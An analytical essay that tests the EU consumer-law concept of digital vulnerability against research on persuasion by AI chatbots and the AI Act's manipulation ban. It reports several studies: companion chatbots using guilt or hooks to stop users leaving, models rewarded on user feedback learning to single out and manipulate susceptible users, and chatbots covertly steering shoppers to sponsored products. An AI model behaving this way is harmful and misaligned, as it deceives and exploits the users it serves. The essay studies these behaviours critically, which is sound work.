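# Digital vulnerability: a consumer-law concept applied to manipulation by AI

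## What does it mean to say that every consumer is digitally vulnerable?

Digital vulnerability, a concept in European consumer law, is the condition of consumers whose digital environment can learn how to influence them and adapt to do so, in ways they cannot prevent. Scholars of law, ethics and communication developed it in 2021 and 2022 as a criticism of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD), the main EU law on how businesses may treat consumers before, during and after a sale. The UCPD specially protects people who are easier to mislead or pressure because of age, infirmity or credulity. The scholars argued that shops, apps, platforms and chatbots that gather data on their users and adjust to them put nearly every consumer in a similar position.

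### The average consumer and the vulnerable consumer

A court applying the UCPD judges a practice against an imagined customer, so it does not need to establish that the practice misled the customer who complained. Under Article 5, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The word "average" is slightly misleading, because judges do not derive this standard from statistics. Ondrejová (2025) explains in *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC* that the number of people who fell for a practice is not decisive, and that what the average consumer would have noticed is a question of law.

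The EU's Court of Justice developed the average-consumer standard before the directive existed, partly to open up markets. German courts used to judge advertising from the standpoint of a superficial and uncritical shopper, according to *The Protection of Vulnerable Consumers under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (Duivenvoorde, 2013), and critics saw such strictness as an obstacle to trade between member states. The Court of Justice expected more of consumers, reasoning that people with enough information can look after themselves. People who are less alert than the average consumer therefore generally have no protection against a practice that the average consumer would have seen through.

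Two provisions soften the rule. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, Article 5(2) substitutes the average member of that group, so a court judges a toy advertisement shown between children's programmes from a child's point of view. Article 5(3) makes an exception for vulnerable consumers, even if the trader was not targeting them. They are members of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, in a way the trader could reasonably have foreseen. EU legislators added this exception after the Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, complained that the average-consumer standard would deprive the directive of its protective character.

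Duivenvoorde goes through the exception's conditions and shows why it matters little in practice. Article 5(2) already covers deliberate targeting, which leaves Article 5(3) with the less obvious cases. The group must be clearly identifiable, yet nobody can say exactly when old age begins. The text also refers to practices that distort the behaviour "only" of the vulnerable group. Read strictly, this would exclude a scheme that deceives confused pensioners if it also deceives a few alert ones. Duivenvoorde doubts that this reading is right, but the wording allows it. The provision covers "practically everything" if courts relax the conditions, because almost any mass advertisement will mislead somebody, and "practically nothing" if they insist on them. He found it difficult to give one clear example that Article 5(2) did not already cover.

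Group membership is also a poor predictor of who is harmed. Duivenvoorde compared surveys that consumer authorities had commissioned in Britain, the Netherlands, the United States and Canada, which asked people about their experiences with practices such as misleading lotteries, false health claims and pyramid schemes. Age, income and social class had only a limited connection with becoming a victim. Older people fell victim less often than other age groups, although their weaker memory and greater isolation might be expected to make them easier to deceive. Self-reports can miss people who never noticed the deception, but the surveys still give some support to the idea that vulnerability depends heavily on the situation, without relying on any claim about digital technology.

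Guidance adopted by the European Commission in December 2021 treats the grounds listed in Article 5(3), which are infirmity, age and credulity, as indicative, so courts might add others. Ondrejová argues that the list is closed and therefore excludes digital vulnerability. Her reasons are that the guidance does not bind courts, the directive fully harmonises national law, and the text lists the grounds without any "for example".

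### From human frailty to digital vulnerability

In March 2021, *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* proposed abandoning group labels altogether. Natali Helberger, Orla Lynskey, Hans-W. Micklitz, Peter Rott, Marijn Sax and Joanna Strycharz wrote the 207-page report for the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which represents national consumer groups in Brussels. It was part of what BEUC, in *Protecting fairness and consumer choice in a digital economy* (2022), calls a "research and advocacy effort". Helberger, Micklitz, Sax and Strycharz then drew on their part of the report for a journal article, *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022). Large parts of the two texts are identical, though the article is more careful in places. The article is conceptual, drawing on published reports, policy documents, articles and books, and it reports no original measurements.

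Proponents of digital vulnerability criticize Article 5(3) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive for treating vulnerability as a trait of the person and ignoring what the market does to her. Being classed as vulnerable also gives a consumer little extra protection, because the seller owes her no additional duties and the judge merely assesses the practice from her perspective.

One alternative comes from the legal theorist Martha Albertson Fineman, who argued in 2008 that vulnerability comes with having a body. Anyone can suffer illness, injury or misfortune, so everyone is vulnerable, and the state has a responsibility for the institutions that leave some people more exposed than others. If Fineman is right, the UCPD is wrong to treat vulnerable consumers as the exception. The legal scholar Ryan Calo reached a similar conclusion about marketing in 2013, arguing that the line between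 ordinary and vulnerable consumers starts to collapse once sellers can look for each person's weak spots.

However, universal frailty is too general an idea to explain anything about apps, so Helberger and colleagues narrow it. They start with the philosopher Joel Anderson's minimal definition, that a person is vulnerable to the extent that she cannot prevent events that would undermine what is important to her. The less control she has, the more vulnerable she is, and what counts as harm depends on her own concerns. In digital markets, a consumer is therefore vulnerable to the extent that companies can affect her decisions, desires and behaviour in ways that she would not condone on reflection and cannot stop. This excludes recommendations she is glad of and pressure she can easily switch off.

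Two further distinctions come from the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds. The first is between inherent and situational sources of vulnerability. Inherent sources, such as the need for health or for other people's affection, are part of the human condition. Situational sources arise from circumstances and may last for days or years. For example, a storm exposes a house to damage, an unpleasant incident at work leaves someone open to bad influence for a while, and a large store of personal data exposes the people it describes to targeting.

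The other distinction is between two states of vulnerability, dispositional (a weakness that could be triggered but has not been) and occurrent (one that is affecting the person now). Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds give the example of childbirth, which can endanger a woman's life. Every woman who could become pregnant has this vulnerability as a disposition, but it becomes occurrent only for some pregnant women, depending on their health, income, location and access to care.

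A persuasion profile is a set of estimates of which influence techniques work best on a particular person. One customer may respond to hearing what her friends bought, another to a large, brightly coloured button. A company that holds such profiles makes its customers dispositionally vulnerable to manipulation, even if it doesn't use them. The vulnerability becomes occurrent when the company exploits it to distort a choice. Helberger and colleagues consider only this exploitation unfair, and their proposals for reforming the UCPD target it.

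The claim that every consumer is digitally vulnerable means that every consumer could potentially be influenced. That is easy to claim, because everyone has biases and nobody is completely immune to persuasion, whether in a street market or in an app. The word "digital" adds something only if digital environments turn this potential into actual influence more easily or more often, or make the influence harder to resist.

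### Architecture, relationship and data

Helberger and colleagues answer with three properties: digital vulnerability is architectural, relational and data-driven.

"Architectural" refers to choice architecture, the design of the setting in which people choose, including defaults, buttons, order and timing. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term in *Nudge* (2008), mainly with examples of settings that someone designs once and leaves in place. App makers can keep redesigning, because they can record what users do, alter the interface at any moment and show different versions to different people. In an A/B test, they show two versions to different groups of users, compare the clicks or sales, keep the version that does better and repeat the process. They don't need to know why it did better. Helberger and colleagues describe this as an automated search for exploitable weaknesses,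 and point out that small developers can do this too, because Google offers ready-made tools for analysis and optimisation.

Consent screens are an example of this self-reinforcing cycle. A platform that profits from data also designs the page where users agree to share it. Its designers can study past behaviour to find the layout that gets the most users to agree, and each agreement gives them more behavioural data to study. Some layouts chosen this way will be dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer, deceive or pressure users into decisions they did not intend.

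The relational property concerns how vulnerability develops over time. The longer someone uses a service, the more its operator knows about her, while she learns little about the operator and finds it harder to leave. Her trust usually grows too. The authors distinguish trust, which is a state of mind, from trustworthiness, which is a fact about whoever is trusted. A company that can test which designs make people feel confident can gain their trust without deserving it. Their example is the commercial health app, which promises better support the more the user reveals. They concede that such relationships can be "empowering and helpful". But an app that knows enough to help a user keep exercising could use the same knowledge to sell her a subscription at a weak moment.

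A good shop assistant also watches customers, adapts to them and remembers the regulars, but cannot run trials on thousands of customers at once and apply the results to each of them the same afternoon. This difference in scale and speed is the most plausible reason for giving digital vulnerability its own name, although Helberger and colleagues do not try to estimate how much influence it adds.

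The third property is about privacy. They argue that a lack of privacy is not itself vulnerability, but that it gives sellers the data to build persuasion profiles. Privacy therefore offers some protection, because a seller who knows less has less to exploit. This property seems less essential than the architectural one because, as they acknowledge, crediting the legal scholar Michael Veale, optimisation does not have to rely on personal data. A shop can find its most effective checkout page from aggregate sales alone, and even a customer who has kept all her data private will see that page.

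### Pokémon Go

Pokémon Go is the article's most detailed case. Players walk through real streets with their phones and catch virtual creatures that appear on a matching map. The game is free, so Niantic, its developer, had to earn money after people installed it, and did so largely through purchases of a few euros or dollars each.

Pokémon Go requires location tracking to stay on, and the app keeps a precise record of how each player interacts with it. Its developer, Niantic, can adjust which creatures appear, which ones hatch from the "eggs" that players collect, where group battles called raids take place and how long they last, and what discounts the in-game shop offers. Players can pay for pokéballs to catch creatures, incubators that hatch eggs after the player travels a certain distance on foot, and passes to enter raids.

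In Helberger and colleagues' account, Niantic changes which creatures can hatch from eggs and observes how incubator sales change. Once it learns which creatures players want most, it announces a limited-time event in which they hatch, and sells incubators in bulk at a discount. A player who wants one of these creatures then has a deadline and an offer that the company has shaped using her own and other players' past behaviour. Raids work the same way. Niantic changes their place, duration and type, and offers discounts on passes.

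The example illustrates architectural vulnerability convincingly, but it is thin evidence of harm, because the authors give no sales figures or test results and call the game "notoriously addictive" without measuring anything. It also doesn't show much use of persuasion profiles. The adjustments they describe draw on the behaviour of all players and lead to events for players in general, so a company could do most of this without estimating what works on any one person. It is also unclear whether the players would disapprove. Someone who enjoys the event and does not regret spending three euros is not vulnerable by Anderson's test, at least on that occasion. The authors seem to recognise the problem, since they call the adjustments persuasive and add "manipulative" only with a question mark.

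Helberger and colleagues use the same game in the 2021 report to illustrate the relational property. Players build up a collection, return for variable rewards and leave more data behind with each visit. The game's use for both purposes suggests that the properties are better understood as parts of one process than as separate tests.

### Vulnerable, but not equally

Universal theories of vulnerability had critics well before anyone applied them to digital services. The political theorist Alyson Cole objected in 2016 that the concept had become so broad as to "obscure the needs of specific groups and individuals". If everyone is vulnerable, the word no longer identifies the people who most need help. The legal scholar Frank Rudy Cooper argued for more attention to how identity and privilege shape people's lives. Fineman had written that vulnerability is universal but that each person experiences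 it differently, depending on their resources. Her critics thought this left too little room for inequality between groups.

Norbert Reich, a scholar of EU consumer law, wanted to distinguish vulnerability from mere weakness so that the concept would not expand too far. Practically all consumers are weaker than the companies they buy from, which is why consumer law exists, so a special category of vulnerable consumers has to require more than weakness. Ondrejová finds the same idea in Article 5(3), where "particularly vulnerable" implies that any consumer may be vulnerable to some extent but that only those who are unusually vulnerable get extra protection.

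The latest objection comes from Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026) in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, a report for the think tank CERRE that had support from Apple, TikTok and Temu, among others. They accept that even robust consumers face structural disadvantages online, but argue that classing everyone as a vulnerable consumer would make the concept "legally irrelevant". They would rather have courts consider digital conditions when applying the average consumer test. Logically, they are right that a category meant as an exception can't cover everyone, but this is hardly what Helberger and colleagues ask for. Helberger and colleagues also consider Article 5(3) the wrong place for digital vulnerability, because putting it there would reverse the relation between rule and exception.

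They reply to Cole and Cooper by distinguishing a disposition to be vulnerable from vulnerability that has materialised. Everyone can have the disposition without being equally vulnerable or always being affected. Biases vary between people and contexts, so a naïve user is more likely to be misled than a tech-savvy one, and a trick that works on one person may fail on another. This meets the charge of logical confusion, since a condition can be universal and still come in degrees, as Anderson's definition implied. It answers Cole's practical concern less fully, because a regulator with limited staff who wants to know whom to protect first learns from the article that risks differ, but not by how much or which groups face the most.

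The reply is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 article's abstract, which describes digital vulnerability as "a universal state of defencelessness and susceptibility" to power imbalances. A user who can recognise and resist a trick is not defenceless. The text's history explains some of the mismatch. The phrase was already in the 2021 report, in a chapter that mentions differences in psychology and circumstances but lacks the later passage on unequal vulnerability. There, Helberger and colleagues wrote that every consumer "is dispositionally vulnerable" to exploitative profiling and targeting. In the 2022 article they inserted "to a varying degree" and thanked an anonymous reviewer for help in refining the argument about uneven biases, but the abstract kept the stronger wording. They argue for the qualified claim, which is the fairer one to judge them by.

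One can argue for "defencelessness" in a narrower sense. Technical knowledge protects people against deception, but the Pokémon Go event involves no deception. A player who understands A/B testing still cannot see which tests she is part of, and cannot turn off her location without ending the game. She can still defend herself by spending nothing or by quitting, and many players presumably do, so even here the abstract overstates the case. But expertise may protect people less from this kind of influence than the contrast between savvy and naïve users suggests, and the paper has no data on how much it protects them.

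## Does the evidence on AI persuasion support the claim?

In their 2022 article, Helberger and colleagues describe chatbots and virtual assistants as products whose "very mission" is to adapt to their users by learning about them. They add that this gives such products the power to persuade, and perhaps to create new vulnerabilities. They were writing in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and had no experiments to cite, so they supported the remark with Calo's 2013 article on marketing. Researchers have since measured AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people.

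A chatbot built on a large language model writes a new message for each user and can answer the objection she has just raised, whereas an app that runs A/B tests chooses between versions its designers wrote. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. The exchange with a chatbot can also continue for months. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes how ChatGPT and Claude let users enter their occupation, interests or values, and store memories about them for later answers.

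Developers can also train a model on commercial results. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion-app company Chai did this. Chai used signals from users' behaviour to train a second model that scores possible replies, so the chatbot could discard the low-scoring ones. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the average conversation became up to 70% longer, which the company said translated into a rise of more than 30% in user retention.

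In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models by rewarding them for pleasing simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users could be manipulated, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show whether any commercial chatbot has learned to do this.

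### Goodbye messages from companion chatbots

Companies market companion chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and some people say goodbye to them before closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of the most engaged ones. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and an operator that earns money from advertising or subscriptions has a reason to delay her.

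The researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six popular companion apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now." The abstract calls these "real farewells", although the user was simulated. Across five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37.4%) used emotional pressure or a hook to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others suggested that the chatbot would suffer if the user left. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, produced none.

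De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six scripted answers. After a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. After a guilt-inducing answer, in which Jessie claimed to exist solely for the user and begged them not to leave, people stayed for 42 seconds.

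Participants' ratings suggested that they stayed out of curiosity and anger, with no sign that guilt or enjoyment played a part. Many also replied out of politeness. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative answer, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to go. The delay comes close to Anderson's idea of vulnerability, since users probably wouldn't have endorsed it on reflection. But they could end it using a prominent button.

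The architectural element is the clearest. In a conversation, a goodbye works like a "close" button, and the operator can decide what happens when the user presses it. The relational element appears in people's politeness, such as when they reassure a chatbot that has just pleaded with them. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, however, the "one more thing" line worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. A ten-minute difference is a weak test of how several months with a companion would affect users.

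The data-driven element has the least support. Everyone in a group got the same sentence, so the hook worked without a persuasion profile. In the app audit, the researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations to keep earlier chats from affecting the replies. An operator could learn from its records which line keeps each user talking longest, but De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from such optimisation, from developers' instructions or from an accident of training. The cause is hard to guess, because Chai had published its method for lengthening conversations, yet its app had the lowest rate of the five.

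Customers' displeasure may not get rid of these messages. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the farewells. Replies in which the chatbot begged or pretended to grab the user's arm made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it. The "one more thing" line did neither, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A company that responded to complaints would therefore drop the cruder replies but keep the "one more thing" line, which is the most effective.

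### How much do personal data add?

Other experiments vary what the chatbot knows about the person. In the best-known one, Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Riccardo Gallotti and Robert West had people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some debaters demographic information about their opponents. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), covers 820 people. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that its opponent would move towards its side were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. Without it, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), the published version of 2025 had 900 participants and a nearly identical main result of 81.2%. That corresponds to GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time, where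 50% would mean that GPT-4 and humans were equally persuasive.

The headline figure overstates the effect of personal data because it compares GPT-4 with access to the data to people without it. Dividing the preprint's result for GPT-4 with the data by its result for GPT-4 without the data suggests that the data raised the model's odds of persuading someone by about half. This estimate is rough because each condition had only 150 debates.

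In a far larger test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average persuasive condition moved ratings by 9.4 points relative to a control group. Personalizing the replies with participants' data added 0.43 points, and no method of personalizing added more than one point. The simplest method put the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it into the model's instructions. The most elaborate used a scoring model trained to choose the reply most likely to persuade someone with the participant's views, demographics and politics.

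General skill mattered more. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's further training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Talking to a model was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

Smaller studies have found mixed results on personalisation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), tailored appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other, and appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined studies that compared models with human persuaders. Results varied widely, and no single factor, such as the model or the topic, reliably explained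 the differences, perhaps because there were too few studies.

Researchers may disagree partly because they count different things as personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* cites work suggesting that personality traits or moral values are more useful to a persuader than demographic facts. A persuasion profile is different again, because the obvious way to build one is to record how a person reacted to earlier attempts to persuade them. Neither the debate experiment nor Hackenburg's gave the model such a record, so their results are stronger evidence against the value of demographics and stated opinions than against the value of persuasion profiles.

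Research on chatbots with memory of earlier conversations comes somewhat closer to testing the claim. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) followed 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had no memory, another had summaries of the previous conversations, and a third had the user's answers to a long survey. As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful, at much the same rate. After the first session, users of the two personalised versions were less willing to take the advice than users of the version without memory. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much may come across as presumptuous. However, the version with summaries had no previous conversations to draw on that day, so its instructions may have been the cause.

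One finding supports the data-driven account. Users disclosed more about themselves as the days went on, and the increase was slightly faster with the chatbot that had memory. This resembles the self-reinforcing cycle of consent screens.

### Changed minds and changed purchases

Persuasion includes honest argument, and people who change their minds may not spend money as a result. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. They define rational persuasion as offering relevant facts and sound reasons while leaving the listener able to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. It wrongs the listener even if it fails, so the researchers count manipulative techniques separately from their effects.

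Hackenburg's political conversations are hard to place on either side of this line. The models persuaded mostly by supplying claims, which sounds rational, but telling them to use facts and evidence also made some models less accurate. With the newer version of GPT-4o, the share of claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A confident falsehood is not a good reason to change one's mind. Still, the falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

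The manipulation experiment included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a public policy, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. Some participants interacted with a version instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others interacted with a version that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards.

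The effect on people's willingness to commit money depended on the subject. In finance, both versions changed people's views and made them more willing than the card readers to stake a small bonus on their chosen investments. In public policy, both changed opinions and made people more willing to sign a petition, but donations did not reliably rise. In health, only the openly manipulative instructions persuaded more people to prefer the other supplement, and neither version made them more willing to give up their bonus for a trial. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in earlier work on charity, where changing a chatbot's emotional style affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

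More frequent manipulation did not reliably increase the model's influence. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative technique when the model was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal, but the two versions were about equally effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of mind.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found a similar effect with hypothetical purchases and emotional dilemmas. Their 233 participants rated one good option and three bad ones, talked to an assistant, and then rated the options again. In the purchase scenarios, participants shifted to a bad option in 61.4% of cases after talking to an assistant with a hidden aim, compared with 28.3% after talking to a neutral one. The paper's abstract gives these figures as 62.3%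 and 35.8%. Giving the assistant with a hidden aim a set of psychological tactics did not make it more effective (59.6%). Participants had no money at risk, which may have made them more willing to accept bad advice.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most informative shopping experiment. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants had something to gain because they expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

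| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Top places in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First places in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

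Readers who noticed no steering scored zero for accuracy. Moving from search to chat made little difference until the chatbot was instructed to sell. The labels and the warning helped more people recognise the promotion, but the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. The models often promoted the sponsored books by expressing doubts about the others or describing them flatly, and this predicted success better than praise for the sponsored books did. Much of this is manipulation by the definition above, because it distorted the comparison readers thought they were getting.

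It is less clear how much the readers lost. After choosing, they could keep the book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot created genuine conviction. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book costing $7.40 on average, so few can have cared much which book they had picked. When readers learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had talked with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can redirect a choice, at least when little depends on it.

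Leading models seem to promote sponsored products when instructed to. In tests by Wu and colleagues, which *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examines, most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle nudge in their instructions. Shoppers have a simple defence, since a short request for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. But a shopper has to suspect bias before trying this, and only 22.3% of readers who faced the openly persuasive bookseller reported any.

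### General skill and individual profiles

If personal data add little to persuasion and general persuasive skill adds a lot, anyone who talks to a persuasive chatbot is exposed, however little the seller knows about them. That would support the claim that all consumers are vulnerable, but weaken the claim that personal data drive the vulnerability. The experiments mostly fit this pattern. The bookselling chatbots promoted titles chosen without regard to the reader's taste, but still raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points over the same chatbot without a sales instruction. In Hackenburg's experiments, instructions and training had several times the effect of personal information.

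Still, these results are averages, and some people may not have shifted at all. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues found differences between countries on every measure, especially between India and the other two countries. In Sabour's financial scenarios, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to shift to a bad option. The evidence fits the qualified version of the claim but not the stronger wording of the 2022 abstract.

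The data-driven part of the claim covers both learning from one customer and learning from all of them. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations and used it to select the replies most likely to persuade. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of openly available models, but only 0.6 to that of commercial models that were already extensively trained. Chai also used the pooled behaviour of its users to lengthen conversations. The evidence is clearer for learning from pooled data than for profiling individuals, which strengthens the doubt about the privacy argument.

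Even a customer without a stored profile reveals something when she says what she wants. In the bookshop, the models tailored their pitch to the reader far more often for sponsored books, and readers chose a sponsored book more often in conversations with more tailoring. This is a correlation, and the readers who invited tailoring may have been easier to persuade anyway. But if the effect is real, a chatbot can get much of the useful information from the conversation, and limits on stored profiles would protect people less than Helberger and colleagues hoped.

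### Months and years of use

Most of these experiments lasted for one session, with paid volunteers and stakes of a few dollars at most. A longer experiment gives reason to distrust first impressions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make it act warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal.

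At first, people found the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. People's sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm versions. A one-day test would have overstated the warm versions' appeal and missed the growing attachment. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations did not make it more engaging, likeable or helpful.

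Four weeks is still short for a product that people may use for years. Influence might fade as users become warier or as the effect of each conversation wears off. In Hackenburg's first study, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change in opinion a month after talking to GPT-4o. Influence might also grow if an operator keeps a record of what has worked on a particular customer and her trust in the product deepens. Helberger and colleagues had that situation in mind, but these experiments do not reproduce it. For advertising, researchers cannot yet turn to observational data either. They normally study online advertisements through large logs of what people clicked, but according to *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026), no such logs exist for advertisements inside chatbots' answers.

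## How much of the idea is in the AI Act's ban on manipulation?

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices, two of which concern influence over people's decisions. Article 5(1)(a), the manipulation ban, covers subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b), the exploitation ban, covers AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of certain people. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks either risks the Act's highest fine, up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

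The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, the amendment postponed other parts of the Act and added two prohibitions to Article 5, but rolled back nothing already in force. The bans on manipulation and exploitation therefore still apply.

Either ban applies only if a practice meets all four of these conditions. Someone must sell or use an AI system. The system must deploy one of the listed techniques or exploit one of the listed vulnerabilities. The practice must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so.

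Even limiting the ban to AI systems leaves out part of what Helberger and colleagues describe. A shop can run A/B tests on its checkout page without AI, and a game company can plan a limited-time event without it.

### From the 2021 draft to the final text

When Helberger and colleagues wrote their article, they could discuss only the European Commission's draft of April 2021. They thought the UCPD's concept of vulnerability was limited and the draft's "equally limited", because the draft named only age and physical or mental disability. But they approved of the draft making the exploitation of a vulnerability part of the wrong, whereas under the UCPD a consumer's vulnerability only changes the viewpoint from which a judge assesses a practice. They also noted that the draft covered physical or psychological harm but not harm to people as consumers.

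| | 2021 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Vulnerabilities | Those of a group, due to age or physical or mental disability | Those of a person or group, due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Link to behaviour | Used in order to distort it | With the objective or the effect of distorting it |
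| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm, which can be financial |

The addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques makes the most difference to consumers, because chatbots mostly influence people through words they can read, which would have been hard to call subliminal. The European Parliament proposed this addition in June 2023, together with the words about effect.

The list of vulnerabilities grew but remained closed. The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days after the bans began to apply. The guidelines interpret a "specific" social or economic situation as a legal status or membership of a disadvantaged group, such as people in extreme poverty or an ethnic minority. Temporary unemployment, heavy debt or migration status may count too. The Commission leaves loneliness out of the exploitation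 ban because any person may experience it, whereas Helberger and colleagues want to change the law precisely because anyone can become vulnerable.

The Commission also excludes targeting based on general facts about consumers, such as what phone they own, how large their city is or where they travel, unless these facts point to a protected group. So the exploitation ban would not cover a customer because of a persuasion profile built from such data, even if the profile accurately predicted her weaknesses.

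The manipulation ban is closer to digital vulnerability because it protects people whatever group they belong to. The Commission accepts that exploiting loneliness may fall under it. According to the guidelines, manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situational factors, and AI makes them more effective because it can adapt to a person's circumstances. The ban also covers people who notice an attempt to influence them but cannot control or resist it, so it would help the expert user who understands exactly how an app influences her but can't stop it. This is close to Anderson's definition of vulnerability, which depends on what a person can prevent.

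### Does manipulation require intent?

Helberger and colleagues had warned lawmakers who might revise the UCPD to avoid the word "manipulation" because, they argued, manipulation requires intent by definition. It had taken nearly a century to free the law on commercial practices from questions about the trader's fault, so that courts could consider only a practice's likely effects, and a test of intent would undo this. Automated optimisation makes this worry more serious, since a company can let software find the most profitable design and truthfully deny that anyone planned to exploit a weakness.

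They do not follow their own advice very strictly. They list "manipulation" among the article's keywords, which is harmless enough because their warning concerns legislation. More importantly, they locate unfairness in the moment "when a seller decides to target" a vulnerability. If software discovers and exploits a weakness, the seller may never have decided to target it.

The AI Act bans certain "purposefully manipulative" techniques that have the objective "or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour. The words "or the effect" do not entirely cancel out "purposefully", because they belong to a separate condition. A court could hold that a company need not have intended to distort anyone's behaviour, but still require that somebody chose the technique for its manipulative power. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes that "purposefully" needs interpreting case by case.

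The European Commission interprets the ban in a way that Helberger and colleagues would probably welcome. It considers a technique purposefully manipulative if it is designed to undermine people's free choice or "objectively" aims to do so. The ban therefore covers AI systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. A model may learn manipulation from examples in its training data, or from human feedback if manipulating the raters earns it higher ratings. The models in Williams and Carroll's experiment, which learned to single out the few simulated users who could be manipulated, fit this description closely. For deceptive techniques, the Commission drops the word "purposefully" and requires only the objective or effect of deceiving people.

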